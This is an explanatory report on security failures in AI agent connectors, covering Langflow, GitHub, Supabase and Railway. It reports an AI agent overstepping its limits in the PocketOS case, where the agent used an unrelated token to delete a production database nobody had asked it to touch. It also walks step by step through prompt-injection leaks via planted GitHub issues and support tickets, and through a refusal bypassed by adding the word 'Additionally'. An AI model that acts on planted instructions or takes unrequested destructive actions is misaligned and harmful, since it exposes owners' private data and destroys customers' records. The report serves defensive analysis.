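Langflow, IBM's tool for building AI workflows, can offer these workflows, called flows, to other applications as MCP tools. It has user accounts and passwords, but a setting called automatic login bypasses them by treating every visitor as a superuser, an administrator with full rights. The setting was still on by default in version 1.12.8. *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (The Hacker News, 2026) quotes a description in the code, which warns that the setting "bypasses authentication and should only be used in development environments", but someone who installs and starts Langflow may never see that warning.

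The default saves a developer a step on their own laptop, but on a server that others can reach, it gives them administrator access. IBM's *Unauthenticated Superuser Token Issuance via Auto-Login Endpoint*, a security bulletin of 2 July 2026, reported that anyone who could reach the server over the network could obtain a superuser token valid for 365 days. Langflow also placed few limits on which websites could contact it, so a malicious web page could collect the token through a visitor's browser.

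IBM rated the flaw 9.8 out of 10 and told users to upgrade to version 1.10.1. The bulletin listed no workaround, although turning off automatic login would presumably have stopped the server from issuing these tokens. A related IBM bulletin, *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution via Auto-Login Bypass and Code Validation*, explained that the token gave access to a code-checking function, which ran parts of the code it checked. A stranger could therefore run programs of their choosing on a server with default settings.

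Besides automatic login, Langflow was open through its webhooks, web addresses that outside services can use to start a flow. IBM's *Unauthenticated Flow Execution via Webhook Endpoint in Langflow OSS* acknowledged that by default these required no login. IBM's *Unauthenticated Cross-User MCP Resource Access and Tool Execution* described a different fault in MCP projects whose users had chosen OAuth. Anonymous callers could still run those users' tools with superuser rights.

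On 21 August IBM disclosed a similar problem in *Langflow is affected by multiple authentication bypass, path traversal*. The default authentication setting for MCP projects was "none". If an administrator had enabled a component called MCP Composer, Langflow treated anonymous callers to these projects as the superuser. IBM said an earlier fix had been incomplete and recommended version 1.11.2.

Langflow 1.13.0 came out on 22 October and turned automatic login off by default. Six days later IBM published a bulletin on four flaws, two of them critical, which affected every release from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8. One critical flaw let strangers bypass the login, and the other let them run code on the server. IBM traced one of the four flaws to "an incomplete remediation of an auto-login security control".

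*MCP as the New Attack Surface* (Trent, 2026) explains that the earlier fixes had shortened the token's lifetime, but the server still issued one to anyone who asked. An attacker could use it to reach Langflow's MCP tools, build a flow containing their own code and have the server run it. The affected versions include 1.10.1 and 1.11.2, which IBM had recommended in July and August. An administrator who had followed both bulletins but left automatic login on would still have been exposed.

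The October fix was also easy to miss. Version 1.12.8 came out on the same day as 1.13.0 and still has the flaws, so an administrator who installed the newest 1.12 release got no protection. IBM offered no workaround, and The Hacker News notes that the bulletin does not make clear whether servers with automatic login turned off are vulnerable. Administrators who relied on automatic login have to set up an account with a password before they upgrade. If they are locked out and reinstall the program, they may permanently lose their flows.

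According to Trent, by early November nobody had publicly confirmed an attack using the October flaws. But the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed six other Langflow flaws as exploited, and Trent reports that attackers used an earlier missing-login flaw in ransomware campaigns. Such attacks first harm the people and companies that run Langflow, whose servers often hold keys to AI models and connections to internal systems.

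### Should remote servers have to require a login?

Many servers do not need a login. A local server already runs under its user's identity, and the July rules advise STDIO servers not to follow the OAuth procedure. Identifying users adds little when a public server searches a software manual. Other servers are on a private network or behind a gateway that checks callers first. Requiring OAuth for every server would put all of these in breach of the specification for little benefit.

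Optional login also makes MCP easier to adopt. A developer can put a small experimental server online without setting up an authorization server, client registration and return addresses. Anthropic reported in July that monthly downloads of the MCP software kits had quadrupled since the start of the year, though this doesn't show how much optional login contributed. If OAuth were required, many developers might also implement it badly. The flaws that Zhou and colleagues found suggest that even those who choose OAuth struggle with it.

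The case for requiring a login is that developers who need one do not always add it, as with the customer records. Padilla blames MCP's design more than careless developers. The maintainers designed MCP mainly for local servers, which the operating system protects. When they added network connections, they did not make login the default in the software kits. Padilla compares this with Elasticsearch and Redis, two widely used data systems that once accepted network connections without a login by default and later needed a large clean-up. In its guidance, the NSA also criticises security controls that implementers may leave out.

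Padilla's remedy would still allow open servers. The kits would turn OAuth on by default for network connections, and a developer who wanted an open server would have to switch it off. Directories of connectors would also show whether each server has a login. Local servers would not be affected, and the owner of a public manual would have to change only one setting. The remedy would probably have prevented the accident with the customer records, unless the developer had copied code from an example that turned OAuth off.

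This looks like a better default than the current one, because forgetting a setting would leave a server closed instead of open. But it wouldn't make OAuth easier to build. A fixed token is simpler, but Padilla found servers whose fixed tokens were predictable or even empty. Vendors could also still set a different default in their own products, as IBM did with Langflow.

### Why servers already running stay open

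A new specification does not change the code on a server set up in 2025. To add a login, the developer has to write or install the code, connect an authorization server and put the new version online. Users then have to log in. Because login is still optional, a developer can update a server to the July 2026 revision and leave it open.

The maintainers have avoided cutting off older servers, which would break tools people use. The July revision requires clients to accept results from servers that follow earlier versions, and it keeps dynamic registration for authorization servers that do not support its replacement. A host application could refuse to connect to remote servers that do not require a login, but this would not stop an attacker, who can call the server with their own program.

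Somebody therefore has to reach the operator of each vulnerable server. Padilla found that most MCP server authors are individual developers, and many publish no contact for security reports. Some fixed a problem within a day, while others did not reply for weeks. A few had abandoned their code while a copy of the server was still running. Servers can also disappear before a warning arrives and come back at a new address with the same fault.

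## GitHub's connector and the leak of private repositories

A login keeps strangers off a server, but a stranger's text can still reach the agent of someone who has logged in. This can easily happen on GitHub, the Microsoft-owned service where developers store and share code in public or private repositories. Anyone with an account can open an issue (a bug report or request) on a public repository, and anyone can read its pull requests (proposed changes to the files). GitHub's official connector lets an agent read issues and open pull requests with the account owner's token. If that token also covers the owner's private repositories, the agent can read those too.

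### How a public issue exposed a salary

In May 2025 two researchers at a security company, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner, got an agent to publish its owner's private information. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes the demonstration:

1. The researchers set up a public repository with a simple Pac-Man game, and several private ones with personal projects. They connected the account to Claude Desktop, Anthropic's chat application, through GitHub's connector.
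2. Playing the attacker, they opened an issue on the public repository. In it they complained that the project's author was not well known, and asked for a section about the author based on everything in the author's other repositories.
3. Playing the owner, they asked the agent to look at the open issues.
4. The agent read the issue and followed its instructions. The token covered the private repositories, so the connector fetched their contents.
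5. The agent opened a pull request on the public repository with the new section, which named a private project and gave the owner's salary and plan to move to South America.

GitHub had no reason to refuse these requests, because each came with the owner's valid token. Invariant Labs presented its finding as a critical vulnerability in GitHub's server, but also wrote that this was "not a flaw in the GitHub MCP server code itself" and that GitHub could not resolve it alone. The second description fits the evidence better. Still, GitHub decides what its connector fetches and which tools it offers, and has since changed both.

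By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call, which could have stopped the leak. Invariant Labs says many users choose "Always Allow" instead and stop watching, though it gives no figure. Even a user who reads every prompt might let the agent read a private repository, since an ordinary task could require it. The clearest chance to notice the leak was the last prompt, for the public pull request.

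Invariant Labs tested the attack on Claude 4 Opus, which it chose as a recent and well-aligned model. One successful attack shows that the owner could not rely on the model alone, but not how often such a model would fail.

### The lethal trifecta

In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison described the demonstration as a case of the "lethal trifecta", his name for the dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An attacker needs all three, so the owner can prevent this kind of leak by removing any one of them, even if the planted text fools the model.

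The owner can keep private data out of the agent's reach by using one of GitHub's fine-grained tokens, which can be limited to selected repositories. With a token for the Pac-Man game alone, the agent would have found nothing private when it looked for the owner's other projects. But someone with twenty projects needs several tokens or has to keep editing one. Invariant Labs suggested limiting an agent to one repository per session, a rule its own commercial product can enforce. This keeps the convenience of a broad token but prevents legitimate work across two repositories.

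Removing the untrusted content means the agent can't read what strangers write. That is a real loss for the maintainer of a popular public project, who may want an agent because strangers file so many issues.

The owner can stop the agent from leaking private data through GitHub by running GitHub's connector in read-only mode or leaving out the tools that write. The agent can then summarise issues but not reply to them. An agent that also has an email connector could still send the data out by email.

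### What GitHub changed in 2025

In August 2025 GitHub began scanning for secrets, such as passwords and access keys, in tool calls that involve public repositories. If its remote server finds one, it blocks the call by default and offers the user a link to proceed anyway. GitHub acknowledged that scanning would not stop leaks of other data. A salary is not a secret in this sense, so the scan would not have caught the information in Invariant's pull request.

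GitHub made three further changes in December. One turned on content sanitization by default, which removes invisible characters, unsafe web code and text hidden inside code blocks before an issue reaches the model. This prevents attacks that a person reading the issue would not see. It would not have changed Invariant's issue, which was written in plain, readable English.

The other two December features are optional. Users can now select individual tools, not just whole groups. Someone who only needs to read files and pull requests can load two tools instead of 27. GitHub promoted this mainly as a way to save space in the model's context window, but it also improves security because the agent can't call a tool that the connector doesn't offer.

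In lockdown mode, the connector shows the agent content in public repositories only from people with push access, meaning the right to change the repository's files. If anyone else wrote an issue or pull request, the tool for reading it returns an error. The connector also filters out their comments and reviews. GitHub's list of affected tools does not include the separate tools for listing and searching issues, so issues from people without push access may still reach the agent through those tools.

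| Setting | Part of the trifecta it acts on | On by default? | Would it have stopped Invariant's leak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token for selected repositories | Private data | No, the user selects them | Yes |
| Lockdown mode | Untrusted content | No | Probably |
| Read-only mode, or no writing tools | Way out | No | Yes |
| Confirmation of each call (Claude Desktop) | Way out | Yes, but users can turn it off | Only if the user noticed |
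| Blocking of secrets (remote server) | Way out, for credentials only | Yes | No |
| Content sanitization | Untrusted content, if hidden | Yes | No |

GitHub turned on the protections that caused users almost no inconvenience and left users to turn on the more restrictive ones. This was understandable, because enabling lockdown mode by default would have broken the connector for many open-source maintainers. But an owner who connected an agent in 2026 and changed no settings had little more protection against Invariant's attack than one had in May 2025.

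Lockdown mode later turned out to have its own flaw. Before showing an issue, the server checks the issue author's access through GitHub. When several people share one server over the network, it should run these checks with each person's own credentials. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Github/Github-Mcp-Server package* (2026) explains that the server kept the first user's credentials and used them for everyone's lockdown checks. A later user's filter could therefore depend on what the first user was allowed to see. The flaw affected companies that ran a shared server with lockdown mode on, not developers running a local copy.

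### GitLost: a leak with nobody at the keyboard

In Invariant's demonstration, a person started the agent and could have refused a tool call. GitHub Agentic Workflows, which GitHub previewed in February 2026, runs agents without a person in that role. The agents run inside GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, and start in response to repository events, such as a new issue. The workflow's author writes the instructions in plain English below a short block of settings.

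Levi's *GitLost*, which Noma Security published on 6 July 2026, disclosed a leak from such a workflow. Whenever someone assigned an issue to a person, the workflow read the issue's title and text and posted a comment in reply. It could also read other repositories in the same organisation, including private ones.

The planted issue looked like a note from a sales executive after a customer meeting, with a short list of questions. One was about the contents of the README (the file that introduces a project) in the public repository, and another was about the README in a private repository. The agent answered both in a public comment.

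The damage was trivial. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) notes that Noma used its own repositories and that the private README contained only a few words of test text. But the agent could have published a more sensitive file in the same way.

Levi writes that an attacker needed only to open an issue and wait, but this works only if something then starts the workflow. Levi says that an automation assigned the issue, while MCP Directory's *GitLost*, an analysis on a website that lists connectors, says the researchers assigned it themselves. A real attacker would need an organisation that assigns new issues automatically, an employee who assigns them by hand, or a workflow with a different trigger. Levi reports that other triggers also worked.

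### Why the protections did not stop it

GitHub had planned for hostile input. In *Under the hood*, published in March 2026, GitHub wrote that it assumes an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't. The agent runs in a sandbox behind a firewall and never sees the tokens. It can't write to GitHub directly, so it proposes a comment or a pull request, which a separate job checks and posts after the agent finishes. GitHub calls these proposals "safe outputs".

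These measures work against an agent that tries to steal a password, contact an unknown website or rewrite code. Noma's agent only read a file that its token allowed it to read and posted one comment, the one action its author had permitted. According to MCP Directory, which reproduces the test's settings, the agent had read-only access to GitHub, and the rule for outgoing comments limited the type of action but not the content. GitHub's checks remove secrets and suspicious links, but not ordinary text such as that in a README.

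Expert Insights reports that the model refused a standalone request for the private file but complied when the researchers put the word "Additionally" in front. The model apparently treated the request as part of the task it was already doing. Levi found the word by trying variations, which an attacker could also do. The specific word probably matters less than the fact that rephrasing the request got past the refusal. Expert Insights identifies the model as GitHub Copilot, but the workflow file that MCP Directory quotes lists Claude Opus 4.6.

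GitHub also had a filter for text from strangers, called integrity filtering. It gives each issue, comment and pull request a trust level based on who wrote it and whether a maintainer has accepted it. According to its documentation from May 2026, GitHub automatically sets the minimum trust level to "approved" on public repositories, so the agent sees issues only from the repository's owners, members and collaborators. Private repositories have no automatic filter.

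This default should keep out an issue from a complete stranger, so it is unclear why the agent in Noma's test saw the planted issue. The settings that MCP Directory quotes take the filter's level from a variable, so they don't show which level applied. If a Noma account with rights to the repository wrote the issue, the filter would have let it through even at "approved". The test therefore shows what an agent does after reading a planted issue, but it is weaker evidence that any stranger could get one past the default.

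But owners do lower the filter, because a workflow that answers the public has to read what people write. GitHub's *Example*, its own model for automated maintenance, sets the level to "unapproved" so that the agent can see issues from contributors and first-time contributors. For spam detection, GitHub recommends "none", which lets in everyone except accounts the owner has blocked.

### The half of the design that GitHub had not switched on

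GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, had already described the missing protection before Noma's disclosure. Its post *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains that the filter is one half of decentralized information flow control, an established security method in which every piece of data and every agent carries two labels. An integrity label records how far to trust the data, and a secrecy label records which private sources it came from.

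A small program compares the labels whenever the agent reads or writes. The agent can write to a destination only if the destination's secrecy label includes everything in the agent's label. Suppose an agent has permission to read the private repository *payroll*, so its label contains *payroll*. It may write to *payroll*, whose label matches, but it may not comment on a public issue, whose label is empty. The program applies this rule however the attacker phrases a request, and even if the model is fooled.

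This rule would have blocked the comment in Noma's test. But GitHub's workflows tracked secrecy labels without enforcing them, and GitHub Next said that integrity filtering "cannot prevent leaks across repos". It planned to enforce the secrecy labels later. Enforcement would stop an agent with access to private code from replying publicly, even when its reply contained nothing private, so owners would need exceptions or a person to approve the reply.

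### Product flaw or misconfiguration?

GitHub's defaults did not give the agent access to private repositories. In January 2026, GitHub Next's *Frequently Asked Questions* answered "Not by default" to the question of whether workflows can read other repositories. In its May documentation, GitHub explains more exactly that an agent can read its own repository and all public ones, but that the author must supply an additional token for it to read other private repositories.

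Noma must therefore have supplied one, and several developers said so on the test's public page. MCP Directory quotes one who asked how this could be GitHub's vulnerability when the researchers had created the token, given it access to private repositories and handed it to an AI. Another pointed out that GitHub, in its documentation, tells authors to give access to as few repositories as possible. MCP Directory replied that a demonstration always has to create the condition it demonstrates, and that the useful question is how many organisations have a similar setup. It gave no estimate beyond a guess that the number is above zero.

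In *GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos*, Levi attributed the problem to a mismatch between the agent's permissions, which span many repositories, and its input, which comes from a public one. This describes the danger fairly, but the workflow's author chose that setup.

GitHub shares responsibility for what the agent can access after an author adds a token. The "allowed-repos" setting can restrict the agent to named repositories, but it defaults to "all", which covers everything the token can open. GitHub's instructions for creating the token offer a choice between "All repositories" and specific ones. An author can also store the token under a reserved name, which lets workflows use it even if the workflow file doesn't mention it. The settings block that MCP Directory reproduces from Noma's test shows read-only permissions and no additional token.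 A colleague who reviewed that file could easily conclude that the agent could not access other private repositories.

On balance, GitLost is an unsafe configuration that the product allowed, more than a bug in the product. Noma used a token that could read the private repository, and a narrower token would have blocked access. However, the danger was predictable, and GitHub Next had described it in print. If allowed-repos defaulted to "current", an author would have to name each additional repository before the agent could read it. A repository listed on purpose could still leak, but the agent couldn't read the rest of the organisation's code, and the list would be visible in the file.

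### What GitHub said, and what it documented

Noma told GitHub about the leak and, according to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026), then published with GitHub's knowledge. Noma had proposed adding a note to the documentation to warn teams about sharing keys between repositories. The Next Web's *GitLost* reported in July that GitHub had neither added the note nor replied to questions from The Register, a technology news site.

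By the end of the month, Callahan (2026) wrote in *GitLost* that GitHub had updated its documentation to describe the vulnerable configuration, but had issued no CVE, security advisory or public statement. Both reports could be right if the update came between them. If so, GitHub did not put the warning where a workflow author would most need it. The September version of GitHub's *Cross-Repository Operations*, which explains how to give a workflow access to private repositories, has no warning about doing this in a workflow that responds to public issues. The default for allowed-repos was still "all".

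In a separate FAQ, also from September, GitHub advises workflow authors to check carefully which credentials they pass to an agent. It also explains how to make a workflow wait until a human reviewer approves its output. A reviewer could have stopped Noma's comment, but authors have to set up the approval step themselves, and it removes some of the benefit of automation.

GitHub released Agentic Workflows for general use on 28 October 2026. *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the release added "enclaves" intended to prevent leaks in workflows that span several repositories. This is the first GitHub feature since the disclosure that addresses the path Noma used. Rojas lists it among the new isolation options, which suggests that workflow authors have to opt in. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation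 and Budget Controls* (2026) cautions that the product's protections don't cover workflows whose authors grant direct write permission or add their own jobs. Other vendors whose agents run in GitHub Actions have faced similar disputes over whether a leak calls for an advisory or a note in the documentation.

### Several connectors in one agent

GitHub's connector alone contains all three parts of the trifecta. A database connector can too, if the database stores strangers' messages alongside private records. Before Invariant's demonstration, Willison had worried more about users who get the three parts by combining different connectors.

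Suppose an employee connects an agent to an email account, a folder of private company documents and a tool for posting on a public forum. Strangers can write to the email account, so one of them could send an instruction that leads the agent to copy a document to the forum. The attack needs all three connectors, so each vendor could honestly describe its own as low-risk. When the employee adds the third connector, the permission page lists only what that connector can do, with no warning that the combination is dangerous.

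The number of connectors is therefore a poor measure of this risk. Invariant needed only GitHub's connector to leak data from private repositories, while ten connectors that only read public reference works would give an attacker no private files to steal. Still, an agent with more connectors is more likely to have all three parts, especially when people add connectors one at a time and never remove any.

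A simple precaution is to let an agent have at most two of the three parts in any one session. An agent that reads strangers' email and posts to the forum would have no access to the documents, which a separate session without email would handle. Some of the most useful tasks, such as answering a customer's question from internal records, need all three parts, so a person has to check what the agent sends out.

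Settings on a single connector help less when an agent uses several. Lockdown mode hides strangers' text on GitHub but not in email, and a read-only GitHub token doesn't stop the agent from posting on the forum. The rule has to be enforced where the traffic of all the connectors passes through, either in the host application or in a gateway between it and the servers. GitHub Next plans to extend its secrecy labels to sources such as the workplace chat service Slack and the project tracker Jira, so that an agent that has read a private channel can't write about it in a public issue. Each new source needs its own component to label the data, while the program that compares the labels stays the same. Those controls would apply to GitHub's workflows, but someone who connects the same services to a chat application on a laptop would still depend on that application's defaults.

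## Supabase's database connector and its read-only setting

Supabase hosts databases for people who build websites and apps, and its connector lets an agent read and change those databases. In mid-2025, researchers at the AI security company General Analysis showed that a planted support ticket could make a developer's agent hand over secret records. Like GitHub's connector, Supabase's supplied all three parts of the lethal trifecta on its own.

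### A support ticket with instructions for the agent

General Analysis imagined a support system whose database held customers' messages in one table and secret tokens in another. Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, describes the attack:

1. The attacker files a support ticket. Part of its text is addressed to the agent in Cursor, the coding editor, and asks it to copy a private table called *integration_tokens* into the ticket.
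2. A developer asks the agent to list the latest support tickets.
3. The agent reads the ticket through the connector and takes the attacker's text for an instruction.
4. The agent reads the private table and adds its contents to the ticket as a new message.
5. The attacker opens the ticket and reads the tokens.

The developer had asked only for a list. Cursor normally asks the user to approve each tool call, but Supabase warns that users tire of approving calls and that part of a call may be off screen.

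### Why row-level security did not help

Supabase's databases run on Postgres, an open-source database program. Its row-level security feature lets a developer set rules for who may see or change each row in a table. A typical rule lets customers see only their own tickets. Postgres applies the rule itself, so it still works if the app's programmer forgets to filter the results.

These rules depend on the role, the database account that sends the query. A customer's role had access to the ticket but not the private table. The agent worked for a developer, and General Analysis wrote that it used *service_role*, a privileged role that "bypasses all row-level security (RLS) protections". A customer had come up with the query, but Postgres could identify only the privileged role that sent it.

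Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) disputed this description, stating that MCP does not bypass row-level security, which remains "fully enforced". It added that the server may run with higher privileges, as it did here. Both accounts can be true, because Postgres enforced the rules for every role they cover, but the agent's role was exempt. A developer who relied on the rules to protect the tokens would still have lost them.

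### The same request under three settings

Supabase had already built two settings that limit the agent, both of which users had to turn on. According to Supabase's *Releases*, the company added read-only mode on 11 April 2025 and project scoping, which confines the agent to one project, on 25 April. On 7 April, Supabase had made the connector require the user's confirmation before creating a project or a branch (a separate version of a project for testing), because these cost money. The connector did not require confirmation before changing data.

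Suppose a developer has two projects, a support system and a payroll system, and uses an agent whose only connector is Supabase's. The developer asks the agent to summarise the support tickets. One ticket contains planted instructions, and the agent follows them.

| Setting | What the agent can read | What it can change | What it can send to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account-wide, with write access | All data in both projects | Data, table structure and deployed code in both projects, and it can pause either one | Secrets from both projects, in a reply to the ticket |
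| One project, with write access | All data in the support project, including the tokens | Data, table structure and deployed code in the support project | The support project's secrets, in a reply to the ticket |
| One project, read-only | All data in the support project, including the tokens | Nothing | Nothing through this connector, though secrets may appear in the summary |

Project scoping protects the payroll data but would not have stopped General Analysis's attack, because the tickets and the tokens were in the same project. Read-only mode would have stopped it by preventing the agent from writing the reply.

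### What "default" meant

People who discussed the case used the word "default" for different things. If a user set no options, the server gave the agent write access to every project in the account. Supabase recommended much narrower access, and in July 2025 its instructions offered a sample configuration that, as Willison quotes them, "uses read-only, project-scoped mode by default". Here "default" described the sample users were meant to copy, not the server, which applied each limit only if the user included the option for it. Archestra's *Connect Supabase to your AI assistants*, a catalogue entry based on the older instructions, still shows a sample with the read-only and project options written out.

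The server's behaviour when no options were set had not changed by July 2026, and Supabase still described both settings as "Recommended by default". But the sample in the connector's repository had become less protective, because it now contained only the server's web address and neither option. Supabase said that its dashboard and documentation would add the options for the user.

That may not always happen. Snap's *Supabase MCP Server*, an October 2026 copy of the documentation for Snap's own cloud service, generates an address that sets neither read-only mode nor a project, though it tells users that the agent can reach every project if they select none. Snap may have altered the page, so this is only weak evidence about Supabase's own version. A connector directory's page, *Supabase MCP*, also offers a one-line installation with the bare address.

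Much less is known about what users actually ran. Supabase gives no figures, and until at least mid-September 2025 it could not easily have collected them, because it did not yet host the server. That month it wrote that "vibe coders", who build software largely by instructing an AI, were working directly on production databases, which hold real customers' data. Some users now never see a configuration file. Supabase's *Developer Update* (2026) announced a ChatGPT app whose 29 tools can run queries and change a database's structure, and a plugin that installs the connector in several coding agents.

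Supabase now hosts the server, and the options are part of the address that each user's software contacts. Supabase could therefore count how many connections use read-only mode and change the default for everyone without waiting for users to install an update.

### How a connector enforces read-only access

In read-only mode, Supabase's connector runs the agent's queries as a Postgres user without write permission, so Postgres rejects any change, however the agent phrases the query.

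Other connectors inspect the text of a query before passing it on. Theory Delta's *MCP database servers’ “read-only mode” is a string check* (2026) examined the code of several connectors and found two that only checked whether a query began with "select", the command for reading data. This check can miss harmful queries because some databases accept several commands in one message, so a deletion can follow a harmless first command. A reading command can also load outside code.

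One connector that Theory Delta reviewed, postgres-mcp, does better by breaking each query into its grammatical parts. But a query can call a function stored in the database, and some of these functions run with the rights of the person who created them. The connector can therefore allow a call that looks harmless but changes data. Such functions can also weaken a read-only role, so an administrator has to check which ones the role may call.

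Theory Delta's evidence shows that users can't rely on the "read-only" label alone, but its title wrongly suggests that every read-only mode, including Supabase's, is a text check. Datadog Security Labs found that Anthropic's sample Postgres connector, which was meant to be read-only, had a flaw that let callers run any command. Anthropic has since archived the connector. Giving it a login without write permission would still have prevented changes to the database.

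Supabase's read-only mode also had a gap at first, because it covered only the two tools that run database commands. Supabase noted that an agent could still create projects and branches. NewReleases, a site that tracks software updates, lists the fix under version 0.5.5, which made read-only mode disable all tools that make changes.

The agent can still read secrets in read-only mode, even if the mode works perfectly. Supabase gives the example of a planted request for all users' personal data, which the agent could then print in its answer. As with GitHub's read-only mode, another connector could send the data out. Willison called the risk "enormous" even with a read-only connector and urged Supabase to explain it much more clearly in its documentation.

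### How Supabase responded

In July 2025 a Supabase engineer replied on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, that the company had begun recommending read-only mode a few weeks earlier. It had also started wrapping query results in a warning to the model not to follow instructions in the data. The engineer said Supabase had tested the warning on weaker models, such as Anthropic's Haiku 3.5, and that the published attacks no longer worked.

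These tests show only that the warning stopped particular attacks; a reworded one might still succeed. The engineer did not claim otherwise and called prompt injection "generally an unsolved problem". Another commenter thought the database connector was the wrong place to stop the attack. They suggested having one model read the tickets and another run the queries, with ordinary code between them to enforce the rules. The commenter acknowledged that Cursor could not do this, because it gives a single model both jobs.

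The engineer also complained that General Analysis had not followed Supabase's procedure for reporting vulnerabilities or answered Supabase's messages. This is Supabase's account, and the engineer gave no dates. General Analysis's published argument was about the design, which gave the agent privileged access to the database while it read text from customers. Advance notice would have given Supabase time to warn its users, but no patch could have removed that weakness.

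By September, Supabase had also experimented with models that look for dangerous text. It concluded that such measures had reduced the risk, but that "guardrails alone aren't enough". Its main advice was now "Never connect AI agents directly to production data." It told developers to use a test database or data with the personal details removed. For companies that run the model themselves, Supabase recommended CaMeL, a design that keeps untrusted data away from the model that decides which tools to call. The commenter had proposed something similar.

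This advice would prevent the leak, since a test database has no real secrets. But it is hardest for the users Supabase was worried about to follow. The same post says that vibe coders do not create separate test databases and have no security team to tell them to.

Supabase also wrote that no customer had reported a data leak through MCP. That is useful evidence against widespread attacks but weaker evidence that none had happened, because in such an attack the developer's own agent sends the queries with valid credentials, and a customer might never notice them.

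Supabase has since made its warnings more explicit, as Willison had asked. In May 2026 it described a support-ticket attack in its documentation, said that the wrapped warnings were "not foolproof", and told users not to connect to production. The October copy on Snap's site is less strict, allowing a connection to production when a task requires it, with project scoping, read-only mode and as few tools as possible.

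The change came after Supabase released ready-made instructions in September 2026 for agents that monitor a project, which they can hardly do without connecting to the live service. In the October text, Supabase tells users to approve only read-only tools in advance for such unattended work, and to have the agent recommend changes instead of making them.

### Which promised features arrived

Supabase's September 2025 post listed five planned improvements. Most were available in some form by late 2026.

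| Promised feature | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Connector for self-hosted databases | Available, with fewer tools and no OAuth login |
| "Production mode", a project setting that blocks risky actions | Not among the connector's options, nor in the 2026 changelog up to early October |
| Branching, for testing changes separately | Available on paid plans, still labelled experimental |
| Connector that follows an app's existing permissions | Available as a separate connector |
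| Access tokens with narrow permissions | Available to everyone since 6 October 2026 |

The separate connector most directly addresses the failure of row-level security. It reaches the database through PostgREST, the software behind an app's web interface to its data. Supabase planned for it to use the app's existing permissions and row-level rules, so a customer's agent should see only what that customer may see. But the connector is meant for an app's own users, and a developer who wants an agent to build or repair the database still needs the main connector.

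Production mode would have been the most useful feature for people who ignore the advice about test databases, because it would have protected the project no matter which address they entered in Cursor.

According to the October documentation on Snap's site, Supabase's connector can now also show a confirmation form before it runs a command it recognises as destructive. The host application has to support these forms, some applications can answer them automatically, and users can switch them off. General Analysis's attack would probably not have triggered a form, because copying a table into a ticket is not destructive.

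The main connector still allows writing to the database unless the user turns this off, although Supabase has changed a similar default in its command-line tool, which developers and coding agents use to manage projects. Releasebot's *Supabase Release Notes* reproduces the November 2026 announcement for version 3 of the tool. The tool's database commands now act on a local copy unless the user asks for the hosted one. Any change to a hosted project needs confirmation, and the default answer is "No". Supabase explained that previously a command without an option "could reach a production database".

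The same reasoning applies to a connector address without options. Supabase said it could change the command-line defaults only in a major version, because existing scripts would break. The connector should be easier to change, since Supabase already tells users to expect breaking changes and says models adapt to whatever tools are available. A read-only default would inconvenience the many developers who use the connector to build apps, but they would only have to change one setting.

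### Narrower tokens

Until August 2026, a Supabase personal access token carried all of its owner's account permissions, in every project. Read-only mode and project scoping restricted the connector but not the token. Supabase (2026) then began testing scoped tokens with a small group of users. The scoped tokens did not yet work with the connector, and Supabase told anyone who needed the connector to create a full-access token. The general release in October added connector support, fifteen months after the engineer mentioned the plan on Hacker News.

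According to Supabase's December 2026 documentation, *Personal Access Tokens*, tokens created in the dashboard are scoped by default, and full-access tokens are labeled "Legacy". Most of the connector's tools need a particular permission, which Supabase checks whatever options the user has set. The September 2025 post had also promised "data-level permissions", but the published list of permissions has none for individual tables. A token that can read the support project's tickets can therefore also read that project's secret tokens.

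Many users may still have broader credentials. Supabase did not revoke old tokens when it introduced the new ones. Users who register their own OAuth application for the connector still have to grant write access to every available scope, according to the October documentation. The command-line tool's browser login also creates a full-access token, so a developer who restricts the connector may still have a token for the whole account on the same computer.

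## Railway's API tokens and the deleted PocketOS database

On 24 April 2026, the date given on the AI Incident Database's *Cursor* page, a coding agent found an account-wide token in a file on a developer's machine and used it to delete the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use to run their daily business. The agent connected directly to the hosting company, Railway, rather than through an MCP connector. Neither PocketOS nor Railway reported an attacker or planted instructions.

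### From a test environment to the live database

PocketOS's founder published the fullest account the next day. According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, events went like this:

1. An agent in Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch.
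2. The agent tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the disk on which Railway keeps a service's data. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for a token and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. Crane had created this token to add and remove web domains with Railway's command-line tool.
4. It sent a single deletion request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs control an account. The volume held the production database.
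5. Railway deleted the volume, and the backups went with it. The deletion took nine seconds.

Railway confirmed the central facts on its blog, where Abdelwahab wrote in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the agent had found a token on the user's machine and deleted a production volume while trying to fix something unrelated. The credential mismatch, the token's original purpose and the nine seconds come from Crane alone.

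When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether other environments shared the volume. It also listed the rules it had broken, including one against running destructive commands the user has not requested. Crane calls this a confession, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model can afterwards give a plausible reason that played no part in its choice. The rules seem to have been real, since Crane says they match Cursor's published instructions and PocketOS's own.

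The next morning, a Saturday, the rental firms that used PocketOS had no record of the people who arrived to collect cars. PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Some newer customers were still paying through the payment service Stripe but no longer had an account in the database.

### A token for domains that could delete a database

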